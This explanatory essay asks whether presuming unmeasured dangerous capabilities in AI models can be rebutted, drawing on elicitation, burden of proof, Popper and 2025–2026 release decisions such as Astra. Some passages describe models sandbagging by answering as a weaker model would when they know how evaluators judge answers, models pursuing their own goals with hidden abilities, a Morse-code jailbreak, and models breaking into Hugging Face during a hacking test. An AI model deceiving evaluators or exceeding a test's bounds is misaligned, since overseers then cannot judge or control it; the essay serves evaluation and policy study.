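# Can the presumption that an AI model has unmeasured dangerous capabilities be tested and rebutted?

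## What does it mean to presume capabilities that nobody has measured?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon. The tests show what a model did under certain conditions, which may be less than it could do, and they cover only the abilities that somebody chose to test. Some developers, regulators and researchers therefore presume that a model can do more than its scores show, or that it has dangerous capabilities nobody has tested for. To presume this is to treat it as true for a decision until stated evidence overturns it. Critics answer that no evidence could overturn such a presumption, so it would block every release.

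Suppose a developer gives its new model a biology test, and the model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, below the 70 that the developer had decided beforehand would signal danger. The test might resemble the example in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, in which domain experts wrote questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. If the developer can infer from this score that the model is unable to help a would-be bioterrorist, it can release the model without special safeguards. Safety researchers call this an inability argument: the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it or its users try to. If the model could in fact have helped, the developer has made a false clearance.

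Until recently, developers normally relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. In April 2025, OpenAI still wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that, in the risk areas it tracked, they were safe to deploy even without safeguards.

### What a score shows

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do some task. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get the model to show the most it can do. The model in the example may have refused half the questions because its developer trained it to. It may have lacked a search tool, or run out of computing time. A patient attacker could get around all of these obstacles. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation of the same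 model achieves.

OpenAI tells its evaluators to try to match what the expected adversary could get the model to do. They run the model at its highest settings, in a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), evaluators may also need to train it further, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. Every evaluation therefore depends on assumptions about the money, skill, time and data available to people who might misuse the model.

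OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly can answer those 30, but somebody may later find a prompt that gets the same model to answer more.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability, because it may guess well or have seen the questions in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new benchmark of 20 recent software vulnerabilities, built because the company worried about this kind of contamination in an existing one. Even without contamination, good written answers about laboratory work are weak evidence that a model could help a novice succeed in a laboratory. A score is therefore a fairly safe lower bound on ability at the tested tasks, but a much less reliable one on the harm the test is a proxy for.

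### Two presumptions

When the dangerous capability does not appear in a test, evaluators have a null result. The developer can respond by assuming the model is more capable than it measured, adding a safety margin to the score to allow for the elicitation gap and later improvements. Suppose that better prompts and tools raised the scores of earlier models by up to 20 points after their first tests. The developer then adds 20 points to a new model's score. If the danger line is 70, a model that scored 30 counts as a 50 and can be released, while a model that scored 55 counts as a 75 and needs safeguards.

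Evidence can justify a smaller margin. If a month of hard work with the best tools raises the second model's score only from 55 to 58, there is probably less capability left to find, and the developer might cut the margin to 8. The model would then be treated as scoring 66, which is below the line.

Presuming that an untested capability is present differs from adding a margin to a score, because there is no score. Suppose the developer tested four of the five stages, with scores of 30, 25, 35 and 20, and ran out of time before the last one, release. It needs a default, an assumption adopted in advance to fill a gap in the evidence. A cautious default would score the missing stage at 70, as if the model had reached the danger line. A single decent test can then replace the default. If the model scores 15 on that test, only the size of the margin is left to argue about.

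People often conflate these presumptions, which confuses the argument over them. A margin is a quantity, so anyone can compare it with how much past models gained from better elicitation. A default can't be checked that way, and whether it can be rebutted depends on how narrowly it is worded. "Assume the model can help with the release stage until we test that" specifies the test that would remove the presumption. The critics' case is strongest against a default such as "Assume the model has dangerous capabilities nobody has thought of", because it doesn't specify a test.

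### High and Critical

OpenAI's framework, for example, ties safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which a policy or law requires stronger protection. OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a person |
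| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

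A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and security controls while the company develops it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and committed to halting further development until it had.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to show a dangerous capability. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. A board committee oversees the process.

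Under this procedure, OpenAI presumes capability in some cases and inability in others. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), one response OpenAI lists is to add a safety margin by using a conservative upper bound on the model's results. But if the automated scores stay under their thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A smaller or adapted version of a model that stayed below High also ordinarily needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has jumped. OpenAI writes that its assessments account for uncertainty about elicitation, but it doesn't specify how large an allowance it makes, so an outsider cannot tell how much the "lower bound" principle changes any particular decision.

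The April 2025 text is version 2. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate governance document to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the older framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework to reflect more capable models. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds above in September.

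### Presuming without believing

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player hacks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. This was a presumption, because there were no test results for these future models. OpenAI based it on older models' scores on exercises much easier than the attacks that define High.

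The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) turned this into a forecast. OpenAI had written "as though" and "could", whereas "likely" expresses a belief. A belief is an estimate of what is true and should change only with evidence, while a presumption is a rule for acting that also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose safeguards cost $10 million, including the cost of delay, and releasing a capable model without them would do $1 billion of damage. Write *p* for the probability that the model has the capability, *C* for the cost of the safeguards and *L* for the loss they prevent. Acting as though the model has the capability is worthwhile whenever

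*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

Here *C* / *L* is 1%. A developer who is 95% sure that the model is harmless should still install the safeguards, and doing so is neither confused nor dishonest. This calculation assumes that the safeguards work perfectly, which they will not, and that somebody can estimate the loss. Under the same calculation, evidence that lowers *p* below 1% would overturn the presumption, even if *p* stays above zero. But if people treat a very large possible loss as infinite, no evidence will be enough.

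OpenAI has used the same kind of reasoning for the next capability level up. It tightened its controls in August 2026 because it could not "rule out" that its Astra model was Critical (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations before a model reaches the thresholds in its framework.

### Rebuttable and conclusive presumptions

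Lawyers have long distinguished presumptions that evidence can overturn from those it cannot, and English law has applied both kinds to the capability of children. It conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime, even if a prosecutor has excellent evidence that a particular nine-year-old understood exactly what he was doing. Until 1998 it presumed the same of children aged ten to thirteen, but a prosecutor could rebut the presumption by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong.

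A presumption about an AI model is rebuttable if some obtainable evidence would be enough to overturn it. A rule that required a developer to try every possible prompt would make the presumption conclusive in practice, because no developer could do that. Chemical regulators, who have used protective defaults for decades, have faced the same problem. Whether any test could show that a model lacks a capability is a harder question, and the critics' case depends on the answer.

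### Who must show it, and how much

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence, and so who loses when there is none, while the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. Suppose ten biologists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model and get none. If outside auditors bear the burden, the developer can release the model, because nobody has shown a danger. If the developer bears the burden but only has to show that the model is more likely than not unable to help, this test may well be enough. It won't be enough if the developer must show that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 100,000.

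Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, made an early case for moving the burden of proof to AI developers. Akash objected to a norm, then common among people who worked on evaluations, of assuming that a model was safe if the evaluation team could not find evidence of danger. Some thought companies should be free to deploy as long as one small outside team, ARC Evals, found nothing wrong. Akash wanted developers to submit evidence of safety for review by a government body, or one that a government had approved, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. Akash put the chance of getting such a system at 50% at most, and conceded that nobody yet had a concrete answer to what evidence would show safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

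*Affirmative safety* (2024) turned the idea into a scheme for regulators. Designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years, and the paper proposes the same approach for advanced AI, with regulators setting the acceptable risk. It also argues that poor understanding of any part of a system is itself a source of risk, which a clean record does not remove. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without disaster. Those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion. Similarly, when tests of a poorly understood model find no dangerous capability, that does not guarantee the model lacks one.

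A practical reason is that the developer also holds most of the evidence: the training records, the weights and the version of the model that does not refuse. An auditor who has only the public product has much less evidence to work with.

*Affirmative safety* illustrates the standard with thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Unlike the reactor figure, these have no time period, so it is unclear whether they apply per year or per model. They also limit risk rather than capability, so a developer could meet them with a very capable model behind strong safeguards. Putting the burden on developers therefore does not by itself require anyone to presume a capability. As evidence, the paper lists a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with the company's security and safety culture.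 According to the paper, research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not specifying the level of assurance, which makes the standard weak.

Some readers of Akash's post worried that strict rules could do harm, as a drug regulator can by keeping out a good medicine, and might hold back careful developers while careless ones went ahead. One reader thought the most obvious reading of the proposal was a ban on all AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Another suggested speaking of a "burden of evidence", and guessed that in practice a company would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red-teaming and found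 no problems. A company could meet that standard, but its report would be another null result, and how far anyone should trust it depends on what a failed search can prove.

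## Can evidence ever show that a model lacks a capability?

The critics' argument starts from what it means to have a dangerous capability. To say that a model can help build a biological weapon is to say that some way of using it, with some prompt, tool or extra training, would produce that help. The rest follows in a few steps:

- One success proves the claim.
- After a thousand failures, or a million, the claim may still be true, because there are always ways that nobody has tried.
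- Testing can therefore never refute it.
- If a developer has to refute it before releasing a model, the developer can't release any model.

These steps apply equally to any model, from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely hold a story together for a page, to the strongest models of 2026. A regulator could not use such a presumption to tell a weak model from a dangerous one.

Few people dispute that proving a capability is absent differs from proving it is present, but they disagree about whether the ban follows from that difference. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, puts the difference first among the fundamental challenges of evaluation.

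### Popper's devil

The philosopher Karl Popper worked out the logic behind this argument in the 1930s. "All swans are white" is a universal statement, which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. "Unicorns exist" is an existential statement, which a single unicorn would prove. Failed searches cannot refute it because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, somebody who has failed to see a unicorn in one place has not shown that there are none elsewhere. "Some prompt gets this model to design a pathogen" is also an existential statement. Its denial, "no prompt does", is universal, so a developer who promises this cannot prove it by testing.

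In the example closest to AI, Popper imagined a theory that there is a finite sequence of Latin couplets which makes the Devil appear if somebody pronounces it in the right way at the right time and place (*Conjectures and Refutations*, quoted in a reply to Pelle's 2019 forum question, *Karl Popper*). Popper believed the theory was false, but denied that any observation could show it. When some of his friends told him it was an ordinary factual claim that happened to be untrue, he asked what grounds they had for thinking so. The claim that some prompt will make a model produce a pathogen design has the same form, and a developer would have to refute it to show that the model lacks that capability.

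He also rejected the weaker claim that failed attempts at least make the theory improbable. He argued that nearly every existential statement is true somewhere in a large enough universe, and that observation can't lower the probability of something almost certain to begin with.

Taken literally, the claim that "some way of using this model produces a pathogen design" is true of nearly every model, because almost any model can repeat a design included in the prompt. This is harmless, since the user already had the design. A useful version of the claim has to specify how much the model adds to what the user already has.

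Unlike Popper's universe, the set of possible prompts is finite if nobody alters the model and its inputs have a maximum length, but there are still too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens. "Some way of using the model" also includes tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet.

Popper did allow that an existential statement, though untestable on its own, can become testable as part of a larger theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties, including a resemblance to zirconium. Researchers then looked in zirconium ores and found it. A comparable theory for AI would state what a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous thing. Suppose that guiding a novice through growing a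 virus requires the ability to work out why a cell culture has died. Then a model that can't make that diagnosis can't guide the novice, and failing a diagnosis test is evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. The inference fails if something else, such as a commercial kit, makes the diagnosis unnecessary.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

The reader of Akash's 2023 post who equated the burden of proof with a ban on AI development also considered what might happen if officials enforced it less literally. Developers might send a government bureau a "proof" thousands of pages long, which only large companies could afford to write. Or they might prove something narrow that has little bearing on safety, such as that the model never produces a racial slur. The reader thought a burden of proof would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe, because a developer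 would then only have to show that its model was one of them.

A similar argument arose over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an early version let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill's requirements impossible to navigate. The group wrote that developers would have to vouch for a model before they had begun testing it and imagine every bad outcome from every app that anyone might build on it.

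This overstated what the bill did. The determination excused a developer from most of the bill's duties, but a developer who couldn't make it could still go ahead with safeguards. The group did have a point about the wording, since the exemption depended on the word "reasonably", and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a month of failed attacks was enough. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed eliminating the exemption. thezvi then assured readers in *Guide to SB 1047* that the standard was reasonable care and that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". A court can judge a developer's care from a finite record of what it did, but a developer can take all reasonable care and still be wrong about the model.

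### Three versions of the claim

One participant in Pelle's thread thought Popper should have counted a statement as factual only if evidence could both confirm and refute it, which requires a limited domain. The same repair works for claims about AI. Compare three ways of saying that a model is dangerous:

- Any method: some way of using the model, now or in the future, would give substantial help in making a biological weapon.
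- Named attacker: a biology graduate with $50,000 and six months could get that help from the model as it stands.
- Rate: the model gives that help in more than 1 in 100 attempts of a stated kind.

Testing can make it less likely that some method, existing or future, would make a model dangerous, but it can't rule this out. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous through existing methods, a 20% chance that it is dangerous only through future methods, and a 50% chance that it isn't dangerous at all. If a perfect search of the existing methods finds nothing, that rules out the first possibility, and the chance of danger falls from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%. Repeating the search with the same methods wouldn't lower it further. Kaur (2026) is more pessimistic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that where success is rare, a null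 result is about as likely from a model that some procedure could unlock as from one that no procedure could, however many prompts the testers try.

Better testing methods can reveal capabilities that earlier evaluations missed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart, like OpenAI, treat scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, and they conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell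 when testers have drawn out the most a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt.

The claim about a named attacker is different because that attacker has limited money and time. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess this claim if the evaluators are better than the attacker at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can gain that advantage by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or by training it further on the dangerous task. They lose the advantage if the attacker steals the weights, so this kind of argument depends on the developer's security. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but it is much harder to judge whether they can outdo a government, since the most capable governments keep their abilities secret.

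*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical red team of 100 full-time contractors that stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the likely terrorists, and its members are more skilled. If they can't elicit a dangerous capability from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. But a developer can't assemble a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which will keep inventing better methods after the test ends. Redwood proposes forecasting those improvements and repeating the test as they arrive, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers.

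A null result from such a team doesn't strictly disprove the named-attacker claim, because one attacker might be lucky or brilliant. But it can make the claim improbable enough to act on, and anyone can judge whether to trust the result by asking who was on the team and what they had to work with.

The rate claim is the easiest to test. Kaur calculates that if a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, there is less than a 5% chance of seeing none in 299 independent attempts. In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi redefine absence as a success rate below a threshold set in advance. They also found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities relied on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

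A measured rate applies only to attempts like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that testers who see only a model's outputs can't reliably estimate its risk when the inputs that trigger the harm are rare in testing and common in use. A low rate also doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. If a model gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who tries 10,000 times and can recognise the right answer has a 63% chance of getting it. Rates suit harms that add up over many uses, such as bad medical advice. For a weapon that somebody needs to build only once, the named-attacker claim is the better one to test.

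### When finding nothing is evidence

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Whether that is true depends on whether the test would probably have found the thing. Write *p* for the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and *d* for the probability that the test would detect it if it were there. If the test never gives false alarms, then after a null result the probability that the model has the capability is

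*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose *p*, the probability before testing that the model has the capability, is 20%, and a test finds nothing. If the test was careful and had a 90% chance of detecting the capability, the probability falls to 2.4%. If it was hurried and had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 18.4%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Both teams would report that they had looked for the capability and not found it.

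If the developer should keep its safeguards until the probability falls below 1%, as in the $10 million example, the careful test isn't enough. A second test, equally good and independent of the first, would lower the probability to about 0.25%, and the developer could remove the safeguards. But two teams using the same prompts and tools will tend to miss the same things, so their tests wouldn't be independent and the second null result would add very little.

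The detection probability, *d*, is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to run the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and see whether the test detects it. Without something like this, *d* is a guess. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a capability is missing. They are right about tests with an unknown *d*, and the buffer-overflow benchmark is a good example of a test where *d* was low. But other tests could have a higher *d*.

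Kaur draws a comparison with medicine, where regulators once took the absence of side effects in small drug trials as a sign of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide ended the practice. Regulators kept the trials but began to require that they be large enough to support the claims made from them. Kaur wants the same for AI, and disagrees with critics who have concluded that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

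### What today's tests can rule out

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) judged current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries sought to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote the first draft, and the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

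The "not yet" in the *Singapore Consensus* allows for better tests, whereas Barnett and Thiergart call the missing upper limit a fundamental problem that more thorough evaluation can't solve. The two positions are compatible if the *Singapore Consensus* means something like the named-attacker claim and Barnett and Thiergart mean the any-method claim, but the *Singapore Consensus* doesn't specify which claim it makes. Its example, a model that gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, doesn't settle this either. Nobody noticed the problem until after the model's release, but it was a failure to refuse. Evaluators could have learned that the model knew how to build a bomb by asking, in plain English, a version that never refuses.

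Evaluations can also overestimate risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. This evidence does not support a presumption that the true danger is always greater than the measured danger.

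All the calculations so far assume that a model which can do the task will do it when asked in the right way. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that without this assumption, testing can miss a capability completely. Suppose a model can tell a working laboratory protocol from one with a subtle flaw. If it knows how its evaluators judge answers, it can answer exactly as a model that couldn't see the flaw would, and asking more questions doesn't help. A model that can't see the flaw, however, has no way to answer as though it could. Behaviour can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but evaluators can conclude that it doesn't only if they assume it is cooperating.

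This serious limit also applies to the named-attacker claim, because a model might fool the evaluators and then cooperate with an attacker. But it is narrower than the original critique. The developer now has to defend one stated assumption about the model, using evidence other than test scores, rather than rule out every possible method.

Risks from a model acting on its own are even harder to rule out. An attacker can use only the abilities that people manage to draw out of a model, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model pursuing its own goals might use abilities no human evaluator had discovered, and an attacker's budget would not limit what it could find. They also doubt that evaluators would know which abilities to look for. For example, a language model also trained on genomic data might identify biological threats that no human had thought of.

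### A rule for deciding

Whatever these tests show, defenders of the presumption argue that it is a rule for acting, not a belief. They say it is therefore a mistake to ask whether anyone can refute it as though it were a scientific theory. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes legal presumptions as practical instructions on how a court should proceed until somebody meets a particular burden of evidence. A prosecutor can overcome the presumption of innocence without disproving every story in which somebody else committed the crime. In Crummey's everyday example, when a friend fails to turn up for coffee, you presume that they forgot rather than that they meant to humiliate you. You would drop the presumption if the friend told you otherwise, even without proof.

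On this view, Popper's logic is correct, and no test can refute the claim that some method would elicit the capability. The presumption can still end if the rule has a stopping condition. Such a rule might read: "Treat the model as capable until 20 specialists, each with three months and a version that doesn't refuse, have failed at these five tasks, using a test that detects the capability in a model known to have it." A developer could meet that condition and release its model without showing that no dangerous prompt exists.

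The critics can answer that this rescues only the rules that state such a condition. "Treat the model as capable until we are confident that it isn't" is worded like a rebuttable presumption, but it lets the person applying it respond to every null result by requesting another test. The rule works exactly as the critics say when a nervous official applies it, because the official will never stop asking for tests. It also hardly restrains a developer in a hurry, who will declare itself confident after a week.

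Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers commit to halting when a model crosses a conservative red line, at least until somebody can make a more principled case for safety. They don't say what that case would contain, so their rule has no clear condition for resuming development. They also admit that they have no adequate answer to what should replace evaluations as the main assurance of safety.

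Even a well-written stopping condition doesn't cover methods that nobody has invented yet. In the earlier example, the possibility of such methods kept the chance of danger at 29%, far above the 1% at which safeguards stop being worthwhile, and no further testing before release could have lowered it. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can accept a clearance that covers only current methods, because it can repeat the tests when better methods appear and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the answer changes. A developer who publishes the weights can't take them back, so its clearance also has to hold against methods invented later.

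## Have such presumptions blocked deployment?

Anthropic and OpenAI began presuming dangerous capabilities in 2025 and kept releasing their best models. Between May 2025 and September 2026, they announced at least five times that a new model might have a dangerous capability they couldn't confirm or rule out. They released all five models to the public, four on the day of the announcement and one 27 days later. The presumption determined which safeguards each model came with.

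### Same-day releases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to deploy a model under such a presumption. Its policy requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required those protections. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that models in the near future might.

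Opus 4 came with filters that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the model's weights. It wanted to develop and test these measures before it had to rely on them. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the presumption could be rebutted, at least in principle.

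Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, only a collection of small gains. With browsing on and refusals removed, the model got the best score yet on questions about laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested it on ten questions that mostly depend on finding obscure papers. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts thought it could cut days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience. They also thought an undergraduate would still lack the practical skills, and that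 the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI reasoned that improvements that looked minor individually could together bring a model over the threshold.

The blog ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. When progress is gradual, any threshold will separate two similar models, even though the result looks arbitrary. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way.

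OpenAI used a test result rather than a presumption to classify ChatGPT Agent in cybersecurity. It placed the model below High because the model could not complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer, even with a rough plan to follow.

By February 2026, OpenAI had a more exact rule for cybersecurity. It had reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches each skill to a benchmark with its own threshold. Passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High, because the benchmarks are easier than real attacks. For instance, the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder. But a model that fails one of the benchmarks probably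 lacks a skill that a severe attack requires.

This rule produced different results for different models, which critics say such a presumption can't do. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* placed that model below High. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it didn't operate consistently enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds, although it had hardly improved on GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the benchmarks. It matched the earlier model at professional hacking challenges and scored 90% to its 87% at exploiting flaws in web applications. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 with the High safeguards, including automated monitoring and a programme that reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that in March the company extended the safeguards to a general-purpose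 model for the first time.

Fortune (2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule this out, so Altman's post presented a possibility as a finding.

A same-day release can also follow a delay. OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent built on more than a year of work, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI delayed any product until they were ready.

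### Astra's 27 days

GPT-6 Astra's wait for deployment was public. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human guidance. The evidence was a few days of internal test results and expert opinion, and OpenAI didn't publish any scores at that stage.

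OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. It began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including the reasoning the model writes out before acting. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Monitoring was using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

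Meanwhile, in continued testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included information about the flaws, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. On the replacement benchmark, which used 20 recent flaws, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

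The most direct evidence, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from laboratory attacks on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work but could not contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra needed 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

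On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with stronger training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitors that can stop a task, and tight limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

Even this conclusion took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the laboratory tests covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on that result.

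OpenAI's doubt ended because it found the capability, so the case doesn't show that a presumption like this one can be rebutted. OpenAI hadn't announced how many failed attempts would have been enough to clear the model. Because of the presumption, OpenAI had already spent more than three weeks strengthening its controls when it found the capability.

It could have delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days. The actual delay may be much shorter, since OpenAI had not announced a release date and Astra might not have been ready in August anyway.

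### The Hugging Face pause

Another interruption at OpenAI that summer is easy to confuse with the Astra delay. In July 2026, some of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not one of these models, which OpenAI identified as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with their refusals reduced for the test.

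| What OpenAI held up | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in | A limited form of code execution returned fairly quickly; OpenAI then reviewed each workload separately |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Mainly the break-in | Two weeks |
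| Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | Higher safety and security standards for training | One large run restarted on 28 August; some small experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September |
| Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical | From 7 August; many workloads were still waiting on 18 August |
| Release of Astra | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical, then found it | At most 27 days |

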